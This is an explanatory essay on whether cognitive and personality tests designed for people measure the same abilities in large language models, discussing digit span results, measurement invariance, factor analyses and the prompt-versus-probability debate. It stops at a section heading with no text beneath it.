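# Do cognitive tests designed for people work on AI systems? Differences in architecture, training and elicitation

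## What does a cognitive test assume about the one who takes it?

A cognitive test is a standard set of tasks that psychologists use to estimate a mental ability, such as memory, reasoning or the understanding of other people's beliefs. Psychologists designed these tests for people, and they are used, for instance, by clinicians to look for the effects of a brain injury and by researchers to study how the mind works. Researchers have recently also given them to AI systems, mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Because these models take in and return ordinary language, it is easy to give them a test item and mark the reply, but much harder to know what the mark means.

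Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving human tests to AI to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. They want evaluators to give up human tests for AI, which is further than many researchers would go. But it is hard to dispute their underlying point that anything that produces answers gets a score, and that the meaning of the score depends on facts about the test-taker that nobody checks during the test.

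### How psychologists build a test

Nobody can directly observe working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds), so psychologists infer it from behaviour. They call this kind of ability or trait a construct. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) divides test development into nine steps, nearly all of which depend on a particular group of people.

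Test developers first define the construct and its limits, then write items, meaning single questions or tasks, for a target population. They should write at least twice as many items as they want to keep. Five to seven experts judge whether the items cover the construct. Next, 5 to 15 interviewees work through the draft while saying aloud how they arrive at their answers, which reveals items that people read differently than intended. The developers then test the items on a larger sample, for which Boateng and colleagues recommend ten respondents per item, or 200 to 300 in all.

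The test's developers use those answers to decide which items to drop. They look at each item's difficulty (the share of people who get it right) and discrimination (how sharply it separates people with more of the ability from people with less). They also run a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of items on which people's scores rise and fall together, to see whether the test reflects one ability or several.

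Test developers drop items that every person passes, because those items don't help to tell people apart. A test designed for people therefore includes very little that everyone can do, and an AI system that failed at some of those things could still get an excellent score.

A raw score of, say, 17 points means nothing until there is something to compare it with. Norms supply the comparison: they are the scores of a large, described sample. For the WAIS-IV, the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used intelligence test, that sample was 2,200 US adults aged 16 to 90, according to *Profile of language abilities in a sample of adults with developmental disorders*. The examiner converts the raw score on each part of the test into a scaled score with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Roughly, then, scaled score = 10 + 3*z*, where *z* is the number of standard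 deviations by which a person lies above or below the average for their age. Age makes a real difference. *Visual Information Processing in Young and Older Adults* quotes norms for repeating digits backwards: people between 20 and 30 manage 5.07 digits on average, and people between 71 and 80 manage 3.92. So five digits is an ordinary result at 25 and a good one at 75. (Which row of the table applies to a language model is anyone's guess.)

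A good test needs two further properties. The first is reliability, which means that people who take the test twice come out in much the same order both times. Researchers usually express this as a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the digit span test, which asks people to repeat lists of digits, *Sleep Disturbance and Its Association With Sluggish Cognitive Tempo and Attention* gives figures between .74 and .82. Reliability isn't enough on its own, since shoe size can be measured very reliably but is useless as a measure of memory. It is also easy to get from a language model, because an evaluator can set the model to give its most probable answer every time, which nearly guarantees that repeated sittings agree.

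Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. This evidence includes convergent evidence, that the scores agree with other measures of the same ability, and discriminant evidence, that they don't simply follow measures of something else. Boateng and colleagues also explain that a test can lose validity if it misses important parts of the construct or if its scores vary with something irrelevant, as when slow readers do badly on a mathematics test. The evidence that human tests are valid comes from people, so new evidence is needed to find out whether they are valid for a different kind of test-taker.

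### The digit span test

In the digit span test, one of the simplest cognitive tests, an examiner reads out digits at about one per second and the person repeats them. In a second part, the person repeats digits backwards. Forward lists in the WAIS-IV run from two digits to nine and backward lists from two to eight, as *Release of cognitive and multimodal MRI data* describes. There are two lists of each length. Each correct list earns a point, and the examiner stops once the person gets both lists of the same length wrong, according to *Sahaj Samadhi meditation vs a Health Enhancement Program*, the protocol of a clinical trial that used the test.

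Failing to recall a list of eight digits reveals something about a person's memory because the sound has faded by the time they answer and nothing is written down. They can only rely on memory, which has limited room. With pencil and paper, the same person could manage lists of almost any length, but the test would then measure copying.

A language model asked to repeat a list of digits is like a person who has been allowed to write them down. Whatever the evaluator types goes into the model's context window, the text it can draw on while it answers. *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) likens this window to short-term memory. In most current models, a mechanism called attention lets the model use all the earlier text in the window as it computes each new word, so the digits are still available when it repeats them.

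Models score far above people on digit-span tests, as one would expect. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six models lists of up to 50 digits. All six repeated them almost perfectly, while the human norm is about seven digits. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave the WAIS-IV digit-span test to six models from 2024, and every one got a scaled score of 19, three standard deviations above the human mean. Because the human lists end at nine digits, they then wrote a harder version with up to 1,600. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successors got every forward item right. But in that version the prompt shows a string of digits together with four answer options, and the model has to pick the option that matches. A person looking at the same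 page could also do this by comparing the strings digit by digit.

De Langis and colleagues treat the score as a measure of memory and conclude that the models have strong short-term memory. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, disagree. They tested 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. The models got 75% of nine-digit lists right, against 33% for people, but because the digits stayed visible, Hou and colleagues write that "these are not capacity estimates". The problem is clearer in their word-list task. People who hear 16 words remember about 7 the first time and add roughly one and a half with every repetition. The models produced 13.5 words on the first round and then didn't improve. The list stayed visible throughout, so the models had nothing to learn, and their lack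 of improvement doesn't show a failure to learn.

Hou and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. The score was interesting because it showed how much a mind can hold once the material is out of reach. It no longer shows that if the context window counts as the model's short-term memory, although this is a coherent use of the term and would make the test correct in finding that memory enormous. Using the term this way also suggests that a model can use anything in its window, which is not safe to assume. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an experiment, NoLiMa, in which 13 models had to find a fact in a long text when the question and the fact shared no wording. At 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), 11 of the 13 were less than half as accurate as they were on short texts, although their developers claimed windows at least four times as long. These models were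 of the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may well do better.

When asked to repeat lists of only three digits backwards, the models in *CogBattery* averaged 61% and people averaged 96%. Forgetting can't explain the models' errors, because all three digits remain in the prompt. The models may instead have trouble reversing the digits or understanding the task. A model's backward score therefore measures something different from a person's.

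### What else the tests take for granted

Bounded memory is only one of the assumptions. Boateng and colleagues cite conditions from the survey researcher Fowler: respondents must receive and understand an item in the same way, know what counts as an answer, have access to the information they need and be willing to give it. These conditions mostly hold among people from one population, so test authors rarely have to think about them.

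Cognitive tests assume that the people taking them share the same senses and way of using language, an assumption that can fail even between groups of people. *Similar digit-based working memory in deaf signers and hearing non-signers* (Andin, Orfanidou and colleagues, 2013) compared 18 deaf users of Swedish sign language with 18 hearing people of similar age, education and non-verbal reasoning. The signers had shorter digit spans, yet they did about as well on a harder working-memory task that mixes arithmetic with recall. One likely reason for the shorter spans is that the signs for digits differ only in the shape of the hand, which makes them easy to confuse. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest difference in working memory. But judged by digit span alone, the signers' memory would have seemed worse than the other task suggests. In such cases the test lacks what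 psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of an ability should have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

The gap between what a cognitive test assumes and who takes it is wider for AI systems than for people. *Uneven Evolution* left out the parts of the WAIS-IV that require hands. An earlier study, *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), left out the processing-speed parts because there was no clear way to follow the procedure used to establish the norms. On the picture puzzles, five of the six models that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested scored below the first percentile. They suspect a limit in the architecture, but say a shortage of visual training data could be the cause. A person whose poor eyesight could lower the score would be given glasses before the test.

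Cognitive tests also assume that the people taking them have had similar experience. We can learn something about a person from a general-knowledge quiz because most people in the norm sample have come across roughly the same facts, and some retained more of them. All six models scored 19 on that part as well, after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The tests also assume that nobody has seen the answers. Researchers call it contamination when test items or close variants appear in a model's training data. Hou and colleagues note that their published materials may be in the training data of their models and that they didn't check. Contamination is a risk for a well-known story about a false belief, but less of a risk for random digits, because a researcher can generate new ones for every sitting.

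A test also assumes that the test-taker understands the instructions. In the flanker task, the test-taker responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the letters around it. When the surrounding letters called for a different response, the models in the study by de Langis and colleagues were right about 40 to 60% of the time, against 93 to 96% for people. De Langis and colleagues concede that the models may just have had difficulty with the idea of a centre, though such scores would usually be read as a failure to ignore distractions. That difficulty would be an auxiliary factor, something outside the tested ability that lowers the score.

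Cognitive tests assume that the test-taker is motivated, and this is the assumption that translates worst to AI systems. In one *CogBattery* task, people had sorted strings of letters by a hidden grammar and then bet sweets on whether they were right. The models got the same bets without the sweets, and 37 of the 54 placed the same bet every time. Google's Gemma 3 27B sorted 86.7% of the strings correctly and always bet low. When Hou and colleagues changed the labels on the bets, many models turned out to be mostly favouring a label. It's hard to see how such a bet could measure confidence when the test-taker has nothing to win.

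### Kinds of system, and ways of testing them

AI systems also differ from one another in architecture, the structure of the computation inside a model. Most large language models are transformers, which are built around attention. A recurrent network instead reads its input piece by piece and carries forward a summary of fixed size. It can't look back at the digits, so the digit span test might come closer to testing its memory.

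The training regime is the data, objectives and stages developers use to train a model. A base model has learned only to predict text, so when asked to repeat some digits, it may well write another exercise instead, as if continuing a workbook. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests and answer questions, and will usually just repeat the digits. A reasoning model has learned, usually through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In a backward span task, it can use those steps as scrap paper. de Langis and colleagues left reasoning models out because the human versions of their tasks rely on speed to keep people from thinking things through.

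A model's score also depends on what the evaluator does. The prompt is the text that the evaluator gives the model. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and passes on its actions. If the harness lets the model run code, the model can reverse a list of any length with one line, so its score reflects both the model and the harness. Elicitation covers everything an evaluator does to bring out an ability, including prompts, worked examples, tools, more computation and further training.

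Linguistics and psychology have long distinguished performance, which is how well a system does on a task under given conditions, from competence, which is its capacity to do the task under ideal ones. Only performance can be observed, so competence has to be inferred from it. A person with a sore throat may do badly on a spoken digit span test without having lost any memory. Evaluators of AI also make allowances for such problems, sometimes in small ways. For example, de Langis and colleagues accepted an answer with the digits in the right order even if the model had left out the commas.

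These scores raise two questions. The first is whether a result transfers between kinds of system, such as from people to a language model, from a transformer to a recurrent network, or from a base model to a reasoning model. The second is what a score means when it depends on how the evaluator obtained it. Both questions arise when models are asked to repeat digits backwards. The models in *CogBattery* often failed with three digits, while the smaller models that de Langis and colleagues tested began to lose accuracy only after 15 to 20. Some of the *CogBattery* models are much smaller than those, and the prompts also differed, with de Langis and colleagues including two worked examples in theirs. It isn't possible to tell from the published numbers how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the prompts.

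## Does a human test measure the same thing in an AI system?

The language models in *CogBattery* were much better than people at repeating nine digits but much worse at reversing three. This is a good reason to suspect that the digit span test measures something different in them than in people. Psychologists had the same kind of worry long before AI, for instance when they translated a test into another language. They developed formal ways to check for measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way across groups.

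### Loadings and intercepts

Most checks start from the linear factor model, which describes how a score on a single item comes about:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the score on item *i*, and ξ is the trait, which can't be observed directly. The loading λᵢ is how many points the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept αᵢ is the expected score when the trait is zero, so it reflects how easy the item is. εᵢ is noise, such as luck or a slip of attention.

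Sühr and colleagues take their definition of invariance from a 1993 paper by the psychometrician William Meredith: F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ). Here F is the distribution of the scores X, ξ is the trait being measured, and g is the test-taker's group. Once you know ξ, knowing g adds no information about the scores.

Few tests meet this standard in full, so researchers also check for weaker versions. Suppose that only the loadings are equal in both groups. Apart from noise, two models *a* and *b* differ on an item by λ(ξₐ − ξ_b), because the intercept cancels out, and the same formula holds for two people. A five-point gap between two models then represents the same difference in the trait as a five-point gap between two people, and researchers can test whether the trait predicts other things equally strongly in both groups. A model and a person, however, differ by (α_model − α_person) + λ(ξ_model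 − ξ_person). The first bracket is zero only if the intercepts are equal, so researchers need equal intercepts as well as equal loadings before they can claim that a model has more of the trait than a person.

A hypothetical test with two items and no noise shows how this can go wrong. In people, the score on each item equals the trait ξ. In models, the score on the second item also equals ξ, but the score on the first equals 2 + 0.2ξ, perhaps because that item rewards familiarity with a certain kind of text.

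| | Trait (ξ) | Item 1 | Item 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Model | 1.75 | 2.35 | 1.75 | 4.1 |

The model has less of the trait but gets the higher total. Subtracting a fixed bonus from every model's score wouldn't correct this. A person's total is 2ξ and a model's is 2 + 1.2ξ, so a model scores higher than a person with the same trait level if that level is below 2.5, and lower if it is above. The totals still rank models correctly against each other.

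In practice, researchers can't see the column for ξ. They would see only that the two items always agree in people, while in models the first rises by 0.2 points whenever the second rises by 1. The example assumes that the second item works in models as it does in people, but the scores would be the same if the first item did and the second equalled 5ξ − 10. The model's trait level would then be 2.35, which is higher than the person's. Statistical analysis of the scores can't show which explanation is correct. Researchers need to know from outside the data which item still works, and such knowledge is scarce for AI systems.

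### The argument for giving up human tests

The position of Sühr and colleagues, in the version they revised in May 2026, rests on invariance. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A psychological test is more than a list of questions. Its items and scoring come from a particular human population, and the scores get their meaning from that population.
2. AI systems don't belong to that population, so loadings and intercepts estimated from people may not hold for them.
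3. The trait may not carry over either, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of beings with bodies and social lives.
4. Scores can stand for the same trait in people and in AI systems only if the test is invariant between them.
5. Researchers who give human tests to AI usually don't check this, and personality tests have failed the check.
6. Evaluators should therefore stop using human tests on AI and develop tests designed for it.

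The premises are hard to dispute, but they seem to support a weaker conclusion than the sixth step. They show that nobody should assume a human test works on AI. An evaluator could accept that, check each test and keep the ones that pass. The conclusion "stop" needs a further premise, either that nearly all the tests would fail or that developing new tests is easier than checking old ones. Sühr and colleagues allow some room for keeping human tests, since they object to transferring human constructs "without substantial evidence".

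New tests would have the same problem, as Sühr and colleagues' list of open questions shows. Developers need a population to calibrate a test on, and it isn't obvious what counts as a population for AI. Some researchers treat each model as comparable to one person, while others treat one model as a whole population because it can give a different answer every time and play many characters. Sühr and colleagues think either choice could be right for some purposes, but that researchers shouldn't choose ad hoc.

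If models are individuals, it is unclear what a representative sample of them would look like. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores for freely available models, lists about 4,500. Many of these are modified versions of a few originals, so a sample of a thousand might contain many closely related models. Calibrating a test on that sample would be like calibrating a human intelligence test on a few very large families. The population also changes quickly, so a test calibrated on last year's models may not suit this year's.

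It is also unclear which traits would be worth measuring. Sühr and colleagues suggest that anxiety might be meaningless for a model, and that some useful dimensions of model behaviour might have no human counterpart. Researchers who test models have a big advantage over psychologists because they can experiment on the test-taker. They can reorder the answer options and retest a model that remembers nothing of the last attempt, or train several models on the same material before testing them.

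Sühr and colleagues also argue that many studies could hardly have produced evidence against the trait. A common finding is that a model's average personality scores look human. On a scale from 1 to 5, average human scores in one reference sample lie between 2.89 and 3.66. A model could score in that range without having a personality, just by answering 4 ("agree a little") to every item. Half the items in a balanced questionnaire are reversed, so that agreeing with "is sometimes shy" counts against extraversion. On those items the model's 4 becomes a 2, which brings its average to 3.

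### Evidence from questionnaires

Most of the evidence on invariance between people and models comes from personality and attitude questionnaires, so it is of limited use for judging cognitive tests. Questionnaires, unlike memory tests, require test-takers to describe themselves, and a model may have been trained to describe itself in a certain way.

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a 60-item personality inventory 100 times, letting its answers vary. They compared the items' loadings, which measure how strongly the answers to each item are related to a trait, with those from a sample of 470 people. One item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was .60 for people, so the trait accounts for about 36% (.60 squared) of the variation in their answers. Across the GPT-4 runs, the loading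 was .25, or about 6% of the variation. They also had to drop 18 items because GPT-4 answered them the same way every time.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the loadings are standardized, so they depend on how much the test-takers differ in the trait as well as on how the item works. An item can work identically in two groups, with a raw loading of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, and still have different standardized loadings. If the trait has a standard deviation of 0.75 in the first group, the standardized loading is 0.75 / √(0.75² + 1²) = .60. If the trait's standard deviation is only 0.26 in the second group, the loading is .25. A hundred runs of one model are a bit like a hundred interviews with the same person, so open-mindedness is unlikely to vary much between them.

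Low variation can't explain some other findings. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr and his co-workers found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. The models' answers also didn't fall into the five groups that psychologists find in people's answers. The researchers still found no invariance when they increased the variation by asking a model to play many different characters. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared people with three models on two personality questionnaires and concluded that the traits may not exist in the models at all.

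A fairer comparison with human data treats each model as one respondent and looks at how models differ. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, did this with 50 models and 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy to cognitive style. They presented each item separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They then reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models, and the second for 12.0%.

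This single component correlated at more than .9, ignoring the sign, with questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and the need for closure, which are supposed to measure quite different things. Plisiecki and colleagues call it the Pinocchio dimension because it seems partly to reflect how willing a model is to claim an inner life. Models disagreed less about many of the items when told to answer as a typical human. Human raters also judged how far each of 289 items described inner experience and how socially desirable it would be to agree with it. Both ratings helped to predict how an item related to the component, and social desirability was the stronger predictor. Together, the six properties they rated, including these two, explained only 22.1% of the differences between items.

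The 47.1% refers to 45 summary scores, not to the raw answers, and reducing each questionnaire to one score discards any other information in the answers. People also tend to give socially desirable answers, so a human sample would also show some shared component. But the finding does undermine a common way of reading these scores. For example, two models may differ on an empathy scale because developers trained one of them to say that it has no feelings.

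In *Personality Without Persons?*, differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in personality scores. This is compatible with the 47.1% figure, because the 3% measures how large the differences between models are, while the 47.1% measures how much of such differences falls along a single dimension. In the same study, four of the five personality traits were nearly indistinguishable in the models, with correlations of at least .92. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 models alongside large human samples, using behavioural tasks as well as self-reports, and reached the conclusion given in their title, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*.

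Factor structure is only part of the evidence for a construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of predictions that connect it to other constructs and to behaviour. If a test measures negative emotionality, for example, people with depression should tend to score high on it. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a theory when it would have been unlikely if the theory were false.

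*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of this kind by comparing 17 models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in practical tasks. The scores didn't match the behaviour, and in some cases the correlation was negative, meaning models with better scores behaved worse. This is a more serious failure than an unfamiliar factor structure, which an evaluator could accept if the scores predicted something useful.

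However, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes two projects that found more human-like structure by changing the test format. One inferred a model's values from its free text and largely recovered the circular arrangement that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz found in human values. The other added detailed scenarios in which the model had to choose what to do, and found sensible correlations between traits. Part of the failure may therefore come from asking models to rate themselves from 1 to 5.

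A comparison of factor structures can also make models look more human-like than they are. Researchers often compare two sets of loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which multiplies the loadings item by item, adds up the products and divides by √(Σλ² × Σμ²), where λ and μ are the loadings in the two sets. By convention, two factors count as equal if the coefficient is .95 or more. If a factor has loadings of .6, .7 and .8 in people and .8, .7 and .6 in models, the coefficient is 1.45/1.49, or .97, even though the item with the highest loading in people has the lowest in models.

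*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a related problem in a study of models that stood in for survey respondents. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, 10 of 37 models did no better on this coefficient than chance, as estimated by shuffling the items, even where they passed the conventional threshold of .85. The procedure searched for the best match between the two sets of factors, and such a search will find good matches even in meaningless data.

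Questionnaires designed for AI from the start are not automatically better. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes one with five factors. All five reappeared, with a congruence of at least .957, when the researchers repeated the analysis on a second set of runs. But those runs came from the same 25 models, so this mainly shows that the models are consistent. What the models reported about themselves still differed from what they did.

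### Evidence from tests of ability

For cognitive tests, the most direct evidence comes from school and university exams. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, checked invariance one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning when test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting it right. Test developers normally use the method to find questions that are unfair to a group such as second-language speakers, but this study used it to compare humans with chatbots.

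They had answers from 931 students to a 22-item chemistry test and from over 4,800 people to the 40-item quantitative part of a university entrance exam. They also collected 20 attempts at each test from each of six chatbots, an older and a newer one from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each item, they estimated a test-taker's ability from the score on all the other items. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

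logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the score on the other items, and G is 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. If the item works the same way in both groups, β₂ and β₃ are zero. If β₂ is not zero, the item is easier or harder for chatbots than for equally able people. If β₃ is not zero, the size of this difference depends on ability, much as in the invented test above.

This method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 quantitative items as working differently for chatbots. To see how many of these might be false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and ran the analysis another 50 times. They got no false alarms on the quantitative test, but they did on a few chemistry items, including one of the ten flagged earlier. Those few items hardly distinguished strong students from weak ones.

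Students and chatbots had similar overall scores on the chemistry questions. On a question that required keeping track of a solution through several dilutions, 43% of the students and 92% of the chatbot attempts were correct. On a question about a diagram of particles that left out the water molecules, 92% of the students and 48% of the chatbot attempts were correct. A student and a chatbot with the same total had often answered different questions correctly, so the total doesn't show that they know the same chemistry.

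These results call for caution because the 120 attempts came from six programs, and the older and newer programs formed two separate clusters. Some of the questions may also have been in the newer programs' training data. In addition, the method assumes that a test measures one ability. If reading diagrams and calculating are separate abilities, some of the flagged items may be good measures of one of them. Even then, total scores would not be comparable between the two groups, because the same total would stand for different mixtures of abilities.

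Other exam data suggest that human tests keep some of their structure in models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarises studies in which models replaced students in trials of new questions. The questions that are hard for students are often hard for models too, though the extent of this varies a lot between subjects and tests. However, the difficulty values don't match. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 items, for example, ten models systematically underestimated how hard the questions were. In the factor model, this is a problem with the intercepts, which are needed to compare a model with a person.

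There is less evidence on classical psychological tasks, but the digit span results in *CogBattery* count against invariance. Models beat people at repeating digits but did much worse at reversing them, which should not have happened if both parts of the test measured one ability in the same way in both groups. An odd distribution of ability among the models could perhaps produce these averages, but the simpler explanation is that the two parts measure different things in models.

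### Is there a general ability in models?

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor of intelligence. Researchers have looked for similar factors in models, mostly using AI benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) rather than human tests. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found that a few factors captured most of the structure. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) describes a three-factor analysis of 5,055 models and 858 questions from six benchmarks. School mathematics problems had the highest loadings on one factor, and questions that invite a popular misconception had the highest loadings on another.

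The researchers chose three factors partly by judgment, because the results stayed stable across random halves of the data and made sense to them. A psychologist would do much the same, but it means we can't tell from the data alone how many abilities models have. One also wouldn't expect a theory of human intelligence to include resistance to popular misconceptions among its main factors.

Finding a general factor, even a very strong one, would not establish what the factor is. If children between 4 and 14 took a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test and had their height measured, all three results would correlate strongly, and a factor analysis would find one large factor, which would be age. This is why intelligence tests compare children with others of their own age. AI models similarly differ greatly in how much computation went into their training, and nearly every benchmark score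 rises with it. Sühr and colleagues therefore suspect that correlations between benchmarks may reflect little more than model size and the amount of training data. They add that agreement with older benchmarks does not support a new benchmark for "intelligence" if the older ones never measured intelligence.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes this objection to factor models in general. They leave out scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the size of the model and its training, and so they confuse size with capability. Scaling laws, in turn, leave out measurement error. The paper's structured capabilities model accounts for both, and it did better than either approach alone on data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. This supports the suspicion that part of the general factor is scale. It doesn't show that the rest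 is an ability, because scaling laws may have done worse simply by treating noisy scores as exact.

Attributing the factor entirely to computation also does little to refute it. Schooling raises children's scores, and nobody concludes that they have acquired only schooling. The main question is whether more training improves one general capacity that helps with everything or many separate skills at once. Both would produce the same correlations. An experiment could distinguish them better, for instance by training a model further on legal questions alone. If its chemistry and arithmetic scores didn't change, whatever had improved wasn't general.

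How one reads such an experiment depends on what one takes validity to be. For Cronbach and Meehl, a test of general ability earns its name by fitting into a network of successful predictions. Sühr and colleagues insist that a test of anything called "intelligence" should fit the network that psychologists established for people, or else use another word. Denny Borsboom and his co-authors proposed a stricter and simpler definition in 2004: a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and if variations in it cause variations in the scores. By that standard correlations are never enough. (A benchmark could, on the other hand, pass as a rather expensive way to measure training computation, which certainly exists and certainly affects the scores.)

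Borsboom's standard is hard to meet in psychology, where researchers can rarely change someone's working memory and see what happens to the score. Psychologists needed decades of experiments after 1974 to become convinced that working memory and short-term memory are connected but distinct. With a model, researchers can directly change the training data or internal parameters. It may therefore eventually be easier to establish what a test measures in models than in people, although hardly anyone has done so yet.

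### Ranking models without measuring a human trait

A third attitude to validity is to ask only whether the scores are useful. Many people who run benchmarks want to know which of two models is better at something, and don't care whether either has intelligence in the human sense. Moritz Hardt, a machine-learning researcher whose view Sühr and colleagues discuss at length, argues that benchmarks have driven progress in the field because they rank models reliably. The best-known evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers rebuilt the test sets of two benchmarks from scratch. The models' accuracy changed a good deal, but their ranking stayed nearly the same.

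A test can rank models correctly without invariance between models and people. In the invented two-item test, totals were not comparable between models and people, but they put the models in the right order because both items worked the same way in every model and a higher level of the trait always gave a higher total.

Ranking models by their total score requires something close to invariance among them, meaning that the test measures the same thing in each model, and this can fail too. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose a developer trains a model further on legal texts, and its accuracy rises by 10 percentage points in law and falls by 50 in chemistry. The model gains about 176 correct answers, loses about 152 and moves up the ranking. Sühr and colleagues use the same imbalance to argue that such a total can't measure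 general intelligence. They also point out that rankings tend to be stable only among models trained on the same data, and the models people want to compare today rarely are.

Sühr and colleagues accept rankings as useful within these limits, so their disagreement with Hardt is smaller than their title suggests. A law firm choosing between two models can compare them on the kind of drafting it needs without asking whether either understands the law. But it can't take a pass on the bar exam as evidence that a model has the other skills of people who pass it. Examiners don't test whether candidates invent court cases, since hardly any candidate would. In Wyoming, a federal judge sanctioned three lawyers who had cited cases made up by an AI system.

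## When does failing a test show that a system lacks an ability?

The *CogBattery* models got about four in ten lists wrong when they had to repeat just three digits backwards. They may often be unable to reverse a list, but they could also get these scores if they had the ability and something else got in the way, such as the wording of the request. Failing a test is better evidence that a system lacks an ability if systems with that ability would rarely fail it.

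Psychologists who study animals know that failing a test doesn't always show that an ability is missing. In the mirror test, a researcher puts a mark on an animal's body and watches whether the animal uses a mirror to find and remove it. An animal may fail because it doesn't recognise itself, or because it doesn't mind the mark. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers tend to forget this when they test language models. Researchers readily doubt a model's successes, they argue, but accept its failures as evidence that it lacks the ability, perhaps because they are anxious not to treat models as human. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a capable model fail: the demands of the task, limits on computation while the model answers, and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

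### Asking about a sentence or measuring its probability

A task demand is something a test requires in addition to the ability it is meant to measure. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder without adding a task demand, whereas putting the sums into stories means the test also requires reading. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested.

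Grammar provides the best-studied example. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model has learned that "every child" takes a singular verb. She can show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better. She can also skip the question and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. A language model gives a probability for every possible next word, so the probability of a sentence is a product:

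P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

"Every child has studied" and "every child have studied" begin with the same two words, so the probabilities of those words cancel out when the sentences are compared. In an invented example, a model gives "has" a probability of 0.02 at the next position and "have" 0.0005. If "studied" is about equally likely after either, the correct sentence is about 40 times as probable. Linguists call these sentences a minimal pair. Because they differ in only one respect, their length and the rarity of their other words can't decide the result.

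The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that Vittoria Dentella and her co-workers asked models in 2023 whether sentences were grammatical. The models did little better than chance and tended to answer yes. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argued that such a test measures both whether the model has the grammar and whether it can report on a sentence when asked.

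Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, picking the more plausible of two words, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and choosing the more grammatical of two sentences. For each task, they measured the model's probabilities directly and also tried three wordings of a question. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best result. The further a question moved from plain word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the directly measured probabilities.

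A small trial in Mandarin Chinese had the opposite result. GPT-3.5 chose the right sentence from a pair about 60% of the time by direct measurement and about 80% of the time when asked. Hu and Levy suspect that the model, which OpenAI had optimised for English, benefited from seeing more Chinese text before the sentence.

The linguist Roni Katzir had already rejected this kind of defence. He argued that people who garble a sentence can repair it if they get more time, but a language model computes its probabilities the same way every time, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy reply that one could treat the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance. Katzir is right that a model doesn't get tired, but if a model can assign the correct sentence a higher probability and still pick the wrong one when asked, its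 answer can't be a complete guide to the grammar it has learned.

### Do task demands hurt small models more?

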